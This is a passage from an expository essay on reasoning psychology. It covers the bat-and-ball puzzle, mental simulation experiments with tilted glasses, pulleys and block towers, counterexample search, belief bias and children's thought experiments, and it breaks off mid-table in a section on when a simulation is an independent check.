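The feeling of rightness has a serious weakness as a warning signal because it depends partly on how easily an answer comes to mind. A misleading cue that is strongly linked to an answer brings it to mind quickly and easily, so the feeling can be strongest when a person most needs to doubt. In their commentary, Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi stress that such biases are widespread in confidence judgments, and that time pressure, the believability of a conclusion and people's beliefs about their own expertise can all affect these judgments.

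Newman and Thompson argue that De Neys has described one part of this larger process, and that his formula omits the feeling that an answer is wrong. For example, many people who have never heard of Gaborone, the capital of Botswana, are still certain that the capital isn't Edinburgh. De Neys replies that "Edinburgh" would have a low strength, which makes the uncertainty *U* high and starts deliberation. But the formula gives the same high uncertainty to someone who has no idea whether Edinburgh is right, so it doesn't distinguish ignorance from confident rejection. That distinction matters for checking claims, because a person who knows that a claim is false can reject it without knowing the correct answer.

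People also have to decide when to stop thinking. Ackerman and Morsanyi point out that under De Neys's rule, anyone whose uncertainty stayed high would never stop. In Ackerman's own model, people require less confidence as time passes, and after a time limit they would rather give up or say "I don't know". Some of the answers they reach after long thought are therefore ones they would have rejected as too doubtful at the start. De Neys welcomes this model as a possible addition to his own.

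### Training the quick answer

If competing intuitions come from practice, teaching should strengthen them, and the results from the French students offer some support for this. The 17-year-olds gave more correct quick answers than the 12-year-olds, and only the older group improved further with time to think. Among the older students, those with higher cognitive ability were better at correcting a wrong first answer, whereas adults with higher ability tend to be right from the start. Petrova reports that the researchers attribute the change to years of schooling, although comparing two age groups can't separate the effects of schooling from those of growing up. The researchers had to drop the bat-and-ball puzzle because too few students of either age solved it.

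Boissin and colleagues tested teaching by having people try the bat-and-ball puzzle and then read a short explanation that gave the correct answer and showed why 10 cents makes the total too high. In a preliminary study, accuracy rose from 21.2% on the original puzzle to 68.3% on a similar one about a banana and an apple. After a second explanation, people had at most 6.5 seconds to read and answer a third puzzle, and 53.9% of those who answered in time were right. That last figure slightly overstates how well they understood the puzzle, because it offered four answers and a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time.

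The main experiments used the two-response method and a control group that received no explanation. After receiving the explanation, most people gave the correct answer on their first, hurried attempt, and the improvement lasted at least two months. They no longer needed to catch and correct a mistake, because the explanation had changed their quick answer.

Practice without an explanation is much less effective. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 versions of the puzzle. Only a handful learned to solve them. Their learning was robust, and it was as likely to start with a sudden correct intuition as with careful thought.

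What trained people have learned is less clear. Boissin and colleagues avoided telling them that the answer is half of what they first think, but people could work out that shortcut, and it works on every puzzle of this form. It fails if a bat and two balls cost $1.30 and the bat costs $1 more than one ball. Each ball then costs 10 cents, while halving the extra 30 cents gives 15. Training can make people's quick answers right on a tricky case, but if they have learned only a better association, they will get a slightly different puzzle wrong.

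### When people know the answer is wrong

Meyer and Frederick's 2023 paper tests whether people correct a quick answer when the experimenter prompts them to doubt it. It reports 59 new studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball puzzle, that tried many ways to make people reflect, including warnings and feedback. These helped some people find the correct answer. But according to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, almost half of the online participants answered 10 cents again even after reading that this was wrong, and Meyer and Frederick call this group the "hopeless".

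Some of these people may have clicked through without reading, a constant risk in online studies, but inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many participants also kept their answer when Meyer and Frederick showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it, especially if the answer was approximately correct. A bat at $1 and a ball at 10 cents add up to the right total and differ by 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar, so someone who checks the difference loosely may accept the answer.

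People sometimes reason their way to the wrong answer rather than giving it on impulse. One of the experiments suggests that most people reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and people are often aware of how they got there. Telling them only that the answer is wrong doesn't explain what is wrong with their reasoning.

People who doubt a quick answer can also sense whether it is too high or too low. In *Second guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019), people given another chance at the puzzle tended to name a price below 10 cents, according to Oaksford's commentary. Such doubt is more specific than a vague unease because it rules out every higher price, but it still leaves several lower prices to choose from.

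Telling people that 10 cents is wrong gives them a perfect warning, far more reliable than their own confidence or any competing intuition. They still have to find the price, which takes a correct intuition, a rule they can apply or some way to try out the possibilities. Similarly, sensing that something is odd about "walk" gives the friend at the car wash a good reason to pause, but it doesn't supply the answer "drive".

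## How a mental simulation is run and used to check a claim

A person who doubts a quick answer can look for a better one by simulating the situation. Psychologists have studied this with a puzzle about two glasses of equal height, one wider than the other, filled with water to the same level. Suppose someone claims that if both glasses tilt at the same rate, the water will reach both rims at the same moment. Most people misjudge this claim if they simply answer, but they do much better if they close their eyes and tilt an imagined glass of water.

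### Five steps

Checking the claim by simulation takes five steps, and different information enters at each.

| Step | With the glasses | What information enters |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim | Both glasses spill at the same tilt | The wording, and what would make it false |
| Set up the situation | Two glasses, equally tall and equally full, one wider | The description, plus what the person sees, remembers and believes about water |
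| Run it | Tilt each glass until the water touches the lip | The starting movement, and sensations from the hand |
| Read off the outcome | Note how far each glass has tilted | The claim, which determines what to look for |
| Compare it with the claim | The narrow glass tilted further, so the claim is false | How strong the claim is: "always", "probably" or "possibly" |

Geometry confirms that the claim is false. As long as water still covers the whole base, a glass spills at the angle θ for which

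tan θ = 2*g* / *d*

where *g* is the gap between the water and the rim when the glass is upright, and *d* is the width of the glass. With a gap of 3 cm, a glass 6 cm wide spills at 45° and a glass 10 cm wide at about 31°.

People can get the right result without knowing this formula. Schwartz (1997), in *Representational Permeability and Physical Imagery*, divides the middle of the process into two phases. In the construction phase, a person combines beliefs, memories and perceptions into a model, which includes constraints on how fast one thing changes relative to another. In the dynamic phase, the person imagines moving one object, such as tilting the glass, and the constraints make a second object, the water, move in response.

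### Tilting an imagined glass

Schwartz and T. Black published experiments on this puzzle in 1999. In the basic task, people hold an empty glass with a black line on it and imagine water up to the line. They close their eyes, tilt the glass until the imagined water reaches the lip, and then do the same with a glass of a different width. They correctly tilt the narrow glass further. Hegarty reports in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004) that people who answered by tilting were almost always right. Their tilts had no systematic relation to the answers people gave from explicit knowledge, so the tilters were not just acting out what they already believed.

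In Schwartz's 1997 paper, the same people did both tasks. Those who tilted the glasses first did so correctly but then still answered the question wrong. Those who answered the question first got it wrong and then tilted the glasses wrongly too.

The people who tilted first had run the simulation properly but failed to use the result. One possible reason is that they didn't clearly know how far they had tilted each glass, so they couldn't compare the two. In one of the 1999 experiments, people could open their eyes after tilting and adjust the glass, and almost all of them did.

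According to Schwartz, the people who answered first imagined the water ending up where they already believed it would, instead of letting the imagined movement determine its position. This is a problem for checking a quick answer by simulation, because the answer has usually arrived before the simulation starts.

Beliefs about what is in the glass don't cause this problem. When Schwartz told people to imagine molasses, they tilted the glasses further than they did for water. Afterwards, they said water and molasses should need the same tilt. Both responses are defensible. A thick liquid lags behind a moving glass, so the glass will have tilted further by the time the molasses reaches the lip. If the glass moves slowly enough, the difference disappears. According to Hegarty, people reported allowing for how quickly the liquid would respond, so at least some of them were aware of making this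 adjustment.

Bodily sensations also affect the simulation, even when they are unhelpful. Schwartz had some people hold the glass sideways and imagine that it was upright. They could picture the water well enough until they began to tilt, but then the image became poor and their tilts were very inaccurate. Other people used glasses with weighted bottoms and consistently tilted them too little. The further they turned a weighted glass, the harder it pulled on the hand, and they thought the water was moving faster. People who only imagined tilting an ordinary glass produced the same angles as people who really tilted one.

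### One part at a time

The glass puzzle has only one moving object and the water in it. Hegarty's own experiments used diagrams of pulley systems, in which a rope runs over an upper, a middle and a lower pulley. Pulling the rope moves all three at once. People took longer to work out which way the middle pulley turns than which way the upper one does, and they took longest for the lower one. If they had been watching a complete moving picture in their heads, they should have been able to report on any pulley equally quickly.

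Their eye movements showed the same order. When asked about the middle pulley, people looked at it and at the upper rope and pulley, but not at the parts further along. They apparently started from the pull on the rope and worked out each movement from the one before, stopping when they reached the part they were asked about.

Sims and Hegarty tested which kind of memory mental simulation uses. People reasoned about mechanisms while remembering either visual and spatial material or verbal material. The visual and spatial material interfered more with the reasoning, and the reasoning interfered more with memory for that material than with memory for the verbal material. Skill at such problems correlates with spatial ability but not significantly with verbal ability. People who think aloud often show a part's movement with their hands before they describe it.

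Spatial memory is probably only part of the explanation. *When it all falls down* (2020) concludes that intuitive physics involves more than spatial cognition and working memory. The two findings are compatible if people hold the parts of a machine in spatial memory but use separate knowledge of how things push, fall and turn.

*Analog Imagery in Mental Model Reasoning* (Schwartz and Black, 1996) gives more direct evidence that people imagine continuous movement. This is John Black, not the Black who worked on the glasses. People saw a still picture of two touching gears of different sizes, with a mark on each, and had to decide whether the marks would meet if the gears turned inward. This is hard because the gears turn at different rates. If one gear is twice as wide as the other, it turns 30° while the small one turns 60°, so a mark 30° from the point of contact on the large gear meets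 a mark 60° away on the small one.

The time people took increased in proportion to the angle the gears had to turn. Hegarty notes that participants didn't know what pattern to expect, so they can't have been producing it to please the experimenters. The pattern disappeared when people learned an analytic method for the task or saw a schematic diagram instead of a realistic picture, which suggests that they had stopped imagining the movement.

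### When a run exposes a bad model

*The Role of Imagistic Simulation in Scientific Thought Experiments* (Clement, 2009) describes an expert in mathematics thinking aloud about whether a weight would stretch a spring further if the coils were twice as wide, with the same wire and number of coils. He tried to picture it and guessed that it would, because a bigger spring feels looser. The guess was correct, but he called it highly uncertain.

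He then tried a different model, in which the wire of the spring bends like a long rod with a weight on the end. A longer rod bends more, so this model also gave the right answer. But in this model, the coils would be further apart at the bottom of the spring than at the top. He knew that real springs stretch evenly, so something was wrong with the model.

After nearly half an hour, he imagined a spring with hexagonal coils and saw that the weight would twist the wire as well as bend it. Twisting is the main reason a spring stretches. He then imagined square coils and found that the spring would stretch evenly, and would stretch more if the sides were longer. He now rated his understanding at about 80%. His answer to the original question never changed, and he found the fault only because he looked at an outcome he hadn't been asked about.

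### From imagining to a rule

Simulation takes effort, and people stop using it when they find an easier method. In a second 1996 paper, Schwartz and John Black gave people a series of problems about rows of gears. At first they imagined the gears turning one after another, often moving their hands. With experience they noticed the pattern and switched to a rule. Davies (2002), summarizing the paper, reports that answers became quicker, explanations became more quantitative and the gestures disappeared.

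Schwartz and Black concluded that people simulate when a problem is new or when their rules are too narrow for it. People can therefore learn a rule by simulating and later use the rule instead. But they have to notice that a rule is too narrow before they go back to simulating, and they have no obvious reason to go back when a problem looks like all the earlier ones.

### Running the same scene several times

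One run is enough for a row of gears. But with a tower of toy blocks, nobody can see exactly where each block sits, and a tiny difference may decide whether the tower stands. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that people handle this uncertainty by running an approximate simulation several times. The proposed simulation is similar to the one a video game uses to calculate how objects fall.

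The model first generates a possible version of the scene. It shifts each block slightly at random, because the observer can't see the blocks' exact positions, and sometimes adds a small push, like one from a draught. It then applies simple physical rules over short intervals until the scene reaches a final state. After several such runs, it combines the results into a judgment.

The natural way to combine them, for a claim that is either true or false, is to count. If the claim comes true in *k* of *n* runs, its estimated probability is

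*p̂* = *k* / *n*

and the standard error, a measure of how much this estimate would typically vary from one set of *n* runs to another, is approximately

SE = √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n* )

If a tower falls in 8 of 10 runs, the estimated probability that it will fall is 0.8, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. Reducing the standard error to about 0.013 would take 1,000 runs. The standard error measures only random variation between runs, so it does not reflect errors in the simulation itself, such as making the blocks far too slippery.

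Battaglia and colleagues compared the model's output with the judgments of 13 people, who rated on a seven-point scale whether each of 60 towers of 10 blocks would fall. For this question, the model's output was the average proportion of blocks that fell, not the share of runs in which the tower fell. If three of the 10 blocks fall in eight of ten runs and none fall in the other two, the tower falls in 0.8 of the runs, but the average proportion of blocks that fall is only 0.24.

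The noisy model's output correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, while an exact simulation, with no uncertainty about the blocks, correlated with them at only 0.64. One tower would stand, but it was so delicately balanced that most slightly different versions of it would fall. Both people and the noisy model rated it among the least stable. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in each person's ratings that people run only about three to seven simulations per judgment.

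Models that combined cues such as the height of the tower, without any simulation, consistently predicted people's judgments less well than the simulation model, even when every tower was the same height. In a harder experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. Some tables had barriers along the edges. When people didn't know the direction of the bump, the full model's correlation with their judgments was 0.89, compared with 0.68 for a version that ignored the barriers. People evidently took into account what the barriers would do.

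These results count against the particular cues that Battaglia and colleagues tried, but a richer set of learned cues might do better. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations on various tasks, but notes that a general enough set of physical rules might do about as well. The original model also covers only rigid objects, so it can't simulate tilting a glass of water. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) extends the approach to liquids.

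### Searching for a counterexample

In the tower example, the two runs in which the tower stands refute the claim that, from what the observer can see, it must fall, but they are compatible with the claim that it will probably fall. A few random runs may not include such a counterexample, so it is better to look for one deliberately. If the tower has a 10% chance of standing in each run, five runs will all end in a fall 59% of the time.

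Johnson-Laird's theory applies this to arguments in words. One example is the argument that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. Kahneman reports that a large majority of college students accept it as valid. To check it, a person tries to imagine a situation in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false, and three flowers are enough to construct one.

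| Flower | A rose? | Fades quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No |
| Third (a poppy) | No | Yes |

In this model, every rose is a flower and one flower fades quickly, but no rose does. The argument is therefore invalid, even if real roses do fade quickly. Nothing in the model moves, so it doesn't need to be run, but it is set up and compared with the claim in the same way as the model of the glasses.

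People often stop before they find such a model. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) describes an experiment with an argument of the same form. Told that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and that some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers, most people concluded that some of the Frenchmen are wine-drinkers. When the second premise was that some of the gourmets are Italians, very few concluded that some of the Frenchmen are Italians.

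In Johnson-Laird's explanation, people start with the same kind of model in both cases, imagining three French gourmets, two of whom are also wine-drinkers in one case and Italians in the other. They accept "Some of the Frenchmen are wine-drinkers" because it sounds reasonable, but "Some of the Frenchmen are Italians" sounds absurd, so they keep looking and think of Italian gourmets who are not French. People can find the counterexample, but they look for it mainly when they dislike the conclusion.

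Some counterexamples are harder to find. Suppose that five students are in a room, and at least three of them jog, at least three write and at least three dance. Must at least one student do all three? The answer is no, although most people would first imagine a student who does. The first two students could jog and write, the next two write and dance, and the last jog and dance. Counting gives the same answer. The three groups need at least nine memberships in total, and five students can hold ten if each belongs to two groups. Four students could hold only eight this way, so there would be no counterexample.

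A person needs to consider every possibility before concluding that no counterexample exists, and working memory limits how many possibilities people can consider. According to Johnson-Laird, most people have trouble with more than three models. One study used pairs of statements such as "Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta" and "Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia". Two possibilities remain if each "or" means "but not both", and five remain if both parts may be true. Among the general public, correct conclusions fell from just over 20% in the first case to under 5% in the second, and among Princeton students from about 75% to under 30%. The most common conclusions fitted only one of the possibilities.

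### When the conclusion is believable

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it by separately varying whether arguments were valid and whether their conclusions were believable. One pair of premises was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which people find hard to believe. Everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the premises, because both could still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and the conclusion would then be false.

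The table gives the percentage of people who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In every experiment, people accepted believable but invalid conclusions more often than valid but unbelievable ones. Validity still affected their answers, especially when the conclusion was hard to believe. One explanation is that people check an argument only when they doubt its conclusion, as they seem to have done with the Frenchmen and Italians.

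Evans and colleagues offer two other possible explanations. People may not understand that a conclusion can be consistent with the premises without following from them, but the bias remained in the third experiment, which stressed this distinction. The materials were also uneven. People rated the believable sentences close to the top of the scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so the unbelievable sentences may have influenced their judgments less.

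People's accounts of their reasoning support the idea that some of them checked. In the second experiment, 48 people explained their answers. Of the 29 who accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. People may invent such explanations afterwards, as Wason and Evans found with the card puzzle, but the difference also appeared among the 16 people who thought aloud while solving the problem. Five of the eight who accepted the conclusion mentioned both premises, and none of the eight who rejected it did.

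Belief therefore interferes at different points. People who had already answered the question about the glasses ran the simulation badly, while people who liked the conclusions of these arguments seem to have stopped after one model.

### A grain of rice

Simulation can change what people believe. Bascandziev and Carey (2022), in *Young children learn equally from real and thought experiments*, studied 119 children aged about six and seven, more than half of whom said at first that a grain of rice weighs nothing. The experimenter balanced a card on a support of six popsicle sticks. One group watched her put grains of rice on one side of the card until it toppled. She then repeated this with supports of three sticks and one stick, which made the card easier to tip. The other group saw the card and the supports but only imagined adding the rice.

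| Support | Grains needed in reality (average) | Grains children imagined (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Six sticks | About 9 | About 17 |
| Three sticks | About 4 | About 9 |
| One stick | 1 | About 3 |

The imagined numbers were at least about double the real ones, but they were in the right order. For the single stick, 51 of the 60 children who imagined the experiment said that one grain would topple the card, although many of them had just said that a grain weighs nothing. Some may have simply assumed that thinner supports need fewer grains, but the children had probably never seen this set-up, so they could not have remembered the result.

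Afterwards, the share of children who said that a grain of rice weighs something rose from 47% to 80% among those who had imagined the experiment, and from 42% to 81% among those who had watched it. Many children in both groups now cited evidence such as the toppling card to explain their answer. Unlike the adults who tilted the glasses and then answered wrongly, the children had stated each outcome aloud and explained why it happened, which may have helped them connect the outcomes with the later question.

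The study had no group that answered the questions twice without doing either experiment, so some of the improvement may have come from the questioning itself. Bascandziev, Brod and colleagues (2025) did include a control group in *Learning from thought experiments in early childhood*. They tested 70 children aged six to nine on the mistaken belief that heavier objects, rather than larger ones, displace more water. Children who imagined an extreme case did better than the controls, even on problems quite different from those they practised. Neither group received feedback.

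The children in the rice study could also have inferred the answer. If a single grain weighed nothing, a whole pile would weigh nothing. Of the 60 children who imagined the experiment, 57 knew that adding zeros gives zero, but none of them made this argument. Across both groups, the share who said that a grain of sugar weighs something rose only from 16.5% to 27%, and few children concluded that every piece of matter must have weight.

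## When the result of a simulation is good evidence

The children who imagined putting rice on a card learned something about weight without weighing anything. A simulation uses only what is already in a child's head, so it is not obvious how it could teach her anything or why she should believe the result.

### Neither observation nor inference

Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue in *Learning through Simulation* (2020) that simulation is a way of learning in its own right. They contrast it with observation, in which new evidence comes from outside, and with inference, which they understand broadly as drawing a conclusion from beliefs one takes to support it.

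Suppose a golfer imagines a swing and the ball lands a few inches to the right of the target. A real swing might end in the same place, but the imagined one shows only where her internal model predicts the ball will go. If her model is biased and imagined balls always land too far to the left, a few real swings will reveal the bias, but more imagined swings won't because they all share it.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that the golfer would have to know what makes her model trustworthy before she could observe it and infer that the world is probably like it. People who run simulations usually don't know that, and they can't say which inputs led to the result or what justifies it. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this opacity, and it is why they separate simulation from inference. For example, someone who solves the water-glass puzzle by tilting an imagined glass may not even know whether the answer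 came from her sense of movement or from a mental picture, whereas someone who solves it by geometry can list her premises.

She can find out more by running the simulation again with fuller or emptier glasses. If the wide glass still spills first, she learns that the water level doesn't affect the answer. By repeating the simulation, she gradually learns how her own model works, and if she ever understood it completely, she could infer the answer without simulating.

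On this account, running a simulation gives a person access to information she already has. Different mental processes can use different information, and her motor system may encode how water behaves in a form that she can't put into words. The simulation produces a result that she can report and reason from. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this representational extraction. It seems a good answer to the puzzle, since information can reach a part of the mind that lacked it without anything new entering the head. The transfer can also fail, as it did for the people who tilted the glasses correctly and then still answered the question wrongly.

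Scientists use computer simulations in a similar way. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a case from the philosopher Eran Tal about the Bose-Hubbard model, a theory of how certain particles behave in a lattice. An experiment in Munich in 2001 seemed to fit the theory, and one in Zurich in 2004 seemed not to. A third group then simulated the theory's predictions and found that the Zurich results roughly matched them. The physicists already had data that supported the theory, but they needed the simulation to recognise this.

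Simulation can also improve the model that produces it, which Aronowitz and Lombrozo call self-training. Their example is Hallucinated Replay, a machine-learning method. Suppose a robot expects a left turn to lead to the kitchen, with its charger straight ahead from there. It turns left but enters a hallway, then goes straight on into a cupboard. An ordinary method would correct what the robot expects after a left turn and after the hallway. Hallucinated Replay also trains the robot to expect the cupboard when it goes straight on from the kitchen it wrongly predicted.

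This helps the robot's predictions recover after an error, which matters in a long simulation because each predicted step starts from the one before. The method does better than comparable ones when a learner has to correct the structure of its model. But the robot still had to end up in a real cupboard to learn that its prediction was wrong.

### Thought experiments as arguments

Norton (2004) argues in *On Thought Experiments* that a thought experiment in science is an ordinary argument in picturesque form, so it involves no special way of learning that needs explaining. Its conclusion follows by deduction or induction from premises the thinker already held, stated or not. Norton has yet to find a scientific thought experiment that he can't rewrite as an argument. He compares crediting thought experiments with extra powers to believing in an oracle that predicts only what its believers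 could have worked out for themselves.

Norton's main argument is about reliability. Thought experiments can give wrong results, and some pairs contradict each other. If people are to rely on them anyway, something within the thought experiment must distinguish the good ones from the bad. Norton thinks this can only be a form that preserves truth or probability, as the form of a good argument does. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) objects that Norton traces all knowledge of the world to experience, and that by this standard logical form could never justify a thought experiment in any deep sense.

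One of Norton's examples uses special relativity, in which a moving object is shorter along its direction of motion. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that it fits exactly. The rod then flies at an angle towards the slot while staying parallel to it. Relative to the plate, the rod is moving, so it is shorter than the slot and passes through. Relative to the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot is shorter and the rod seems unable to pass. This contradiction could wrongly suggest that moving objects don't really shrink.

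The mistake is to assume that the rod and slot are parallel in both views. If they are parallel as seen from the plate, they are tilted relative to each other as seen from the rod, and the tilt lets the longer rod through the shorter slot. A person could picture the rod's view repeatedly without noticing this, because every picture would contain the same false assumption. Writing the reasoning out as an argument turns the assumption into a separate premise that someone can question.

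Norton makes a strong case about what justifies a result, but a weaker one about how people reach it. The people who tilted imagined glasses don't seem to have been working through premises, though they are not quite a counterexample, because Norton limits his claim to thought experiments in science. Lombrozo, in *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, accepts that people can restate such episodes as arguments, but denies that the two are psychologically the same.

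Pictures and arguments can also work together. *Towards a dual process epistemology of imagination* (Stuart, 2019) gives an example from the sixteenth century, when Simon Stevin considered a chain draped over a frictionless triangular prism, with its ends level. Some people immediately "see" the chain slide to one side. Stevin imagined joining the ends under the prism to make a loop. If the loop slid at all, it would slide forever. Perpetual motion is impossible, so the loop must stay still. The part hanging below pulls equally on both sides, so removing it makes no difference, and the original chain must stay still too.

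In Stuart's analysis, deliberate imagining sets up the scene and changes it, while automatic imagining supplies what happens next. He thinks automatic imagining can be trusted when the person has enough relevant experience. For example, an experienced firefighter who suddenly pictures a burst of flame behind a closed door is probably right not to open it. Deliberate imagining can be trusted when it follows rules that fit the system being imagined, which makes it the better guide in unfamiliar situations.

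### Proposing an idea and establishing it

In *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), the philosopher Tamar Gendler argues that having a mental image can play a crucial part in forming a belief, and that this process, though fallible, may sometimes be reliable enough to justify the belief.

Spaulding, in *Imagination Through Knowledge*, gives imagination a smaller role. A person who has to get a couch through a doorway might imagine pushing it straight in, turning it on its side, or angling it around the frame, but picturing these plans doesn't show which will work. In Spaulding's view, imagination generates the ideas, and other abilities, such as memory and reasoning, have to evaluate them before they count as knowledge. Even when someone imagines only one plan, failing to think of alternatives doesn't justify it.

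Gendler could reply that perception is sometimes wrong too, yet people still gain knowledge from it. Spaulding answers a similar objection by pointing out that people can't perceive whatever they like and that perception has its own mechanisms for correcting errors, whereas the checks on imagination come from outside it.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as imagination. Spaulding places background knowledge outside it, although she accepts that such knowledge influences which scenes people imagine. Aronowitz and Lombrozo count the model, including the knowledge of water built into it, as part of the simulation. On both views, the result depends on whether that knowledge is accurate. A person who pictures the couch in perfect detail but misremembers the width of the door can't rely on the image to tell whether the couch will fit.

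### One moving object at a time

Even an accurate model is of limited use if a person can't run all of it. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman report nine preregistered experiments with 313 people on how many moving objects the imagination can handle. People watched an animated ball and then imagined its motion continuing to a set point, such as its landing. According to an earlier abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* (2024), the researchers compared people's answers with the true landing time from a physics simulation.

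People's estimates were close to the truth with one ball, but their answers changed substantially with two. Balaban and Ullman compared these answers with a parallel model, which moves both balls together, and a serial model, which moves only one at a time. Suppose two balls would land after 1 second and 1.5 seconds. Someone who moves them together will report those times, while someone who brings the first ball all the way down before starting on the second will have the second landing after 2.5 seconds. The serial model fitted people's answers better.

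The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The limit did not come from the difficulty of giving two responses, and it remained when the physics was extremely simple. It shrank, but did not disappear, when very strong cues suggested that the balls belonged together. According to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), people did much better when both balls stayed visible until they landed, and offering money for correct answers made no apparent difference.

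The limits on tracking visible objects are looser, but they depend on speed. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* reports that people can follow as many as eight or nine slow objects but perhaps only one very fast one. People are also limited in how many still pictures they can imagine at once. A researcher writing in Undark describes experiments in which imagining a picture normally influenced what people saw next, but the effect fell to chance when they had to imagine three or four items.

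A limit of one moving object is hard to reconcile with the physics-engine account of the block towers, in which ten blocks fall together. Ullman favours that kind of account, and says he can close his eyes and see a whole tower fall without sensing any limit. People may imagine the tower moving as a single group, or judge towers by some process other than deliberate imagining. Either way, the feeling of watching a whole scene unfold is poor evidence that a person has simulated all of it.

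When a claim is about things that move independently, it is safer to simulate each one separately. For example, to check whether two cars will reach a junction together, one can imagine each car alone, estimate when it arrives, and compare the times. That won't work for two balls that may collide on the way, because each ball's path then depends on the other's.

### Simulating only part of the scene

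People who can't simulate a whole scene may simulate only the part that seems relevant, and this can produce odd errors. In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely certain events were. People rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

The result is a serious problem for the idea that people simulate the whole scene several times and count the outcomes. In any set of runs, two events can't happen together more often than either one happens.

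Ilona Bass and colleagues, who include Ullman, proposed an explanation in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (2021). They suggest that people move only the objects they consider relevant, and that the question affects which objects those are. Suppose a red ball is rolling slowly towards a hole and will probably stop short, but a blue ball is about to hit it from behind. With the blue ball in the scene, the red one drops into the hole in 80% of runs. Without it, the figure is 10%. A person asked only whether the red ball will drop in might include the blue ball in 40% of their runs, which gives

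0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

Suppose the question is instead whether the blue ball will hit the red one and the red one will drop in. Because this wording mentions the blue ball, the person includes it in every run and might answer 0.75, almost twice as high as before. Both answers are reasonable given what the person simulated, but the person simulated a different scene each time.

These numbers are invented, but Bass and colleagues found that their own model closely fitted people's judgments on scenes like those of Ludwin-Peery and colleagues. Partial simulation is therefore a credible explanation, though a good fit doesn't rule out that people weren't simulating at all and simply found the fuller story more convincing. Either way, the wording of a claim can affect whether a check of it succeeds; for example, asking only about the red ball makes it easy to overlook the blue one.

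### Problems that simulation doesn't suit

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue in *The scope and limits of simulation in automated reasoning* (2016) that simulation works best for prediction, when the reasoner has complete information and a good theory, and when the scales of time and space aren't extreme. Many everyday questions fail at least one of these conditions.

Suppose, for example, someone claims that a coin in a sealed jar will still be there after a child shakes the jar for a minute. A solid object can't leave a closed container while the container stays intact, and this rule covers every way of shaking the jar. A simulation would need the shape of the jar, the position of the coin and every movement of the child's hand, and it would cover only one way of shaking. It might also get the answer wrong. Simple game physics can let a fast object pass through a thin wall, because it is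 on one side at one time step and on the other side at the next.

Simulation is also harder to use for questions about the past, because someone first has to think of the possible causes. If the kitchen floor is wet, a simulation can show that a leaking pipe would have wet it, but only once someone has thought of the pipe. The same is true of the dog's bowl and the open window.

One reply is that minds don't need complete or exact simulations. Ullman studies workarounds that might make mental simulation feasible, including partial simulation. This answers the objection that simulation takes too much computation, but the shortcuts introduce their own errors. It doesn't help much with the jar, where a person has no reason to simulate at all.

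Other researchers doubt that people simulate even when the problem suits it. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes recent experiments in which people seemed to rely on a learned link between what they saw and how they responded. The link was efficient and good enough for the task, but inflexible. The paper describes the debate as unresolved. Most likely, people simulate some scenes and use rules or learned shortcuts for others. Davis and Marcus's conditions are useful for checking claims whatever people usually do. Simulation often suits a claim about what will happen on one occasion, but a claim about every possible occasion usually needs a rule.

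### A check that doesn't repeat the error

A simulation can avoid all these limits and still be worthless as a check. The friend in the car wash example could test the answer "walk" by imagining it. The man leaves his house, walks 50 metres and arrives in under a minute, so the plan seems to work. But the friend built the scene from what the question first called to mind, a man and a short distance, and never noticed that the car stayed at home. If the friend then pictures the car wash, he may put a car in it without asking how it got there, because car washes usually have cars in them.

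A check informs only if it doesn't repeat the error it is meant to catch. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, makes this precise. Suppose a person thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and then runs a simulation. Call the result a yes if the claim comes out true in the simulation. If true claims get a yes 90% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, then after a yes

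P(true | yes) = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91

After a no, the probability falls to 0.07 / 0.31, or about 0.23. But if the person copied the set-up from the same association that produced the quick answer, the simulation almost always gives a yes, whether the claim is true or false.

| Set-up of the simulation | Yes if true | Yes if false | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
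|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the quick answer | 90% | 20% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
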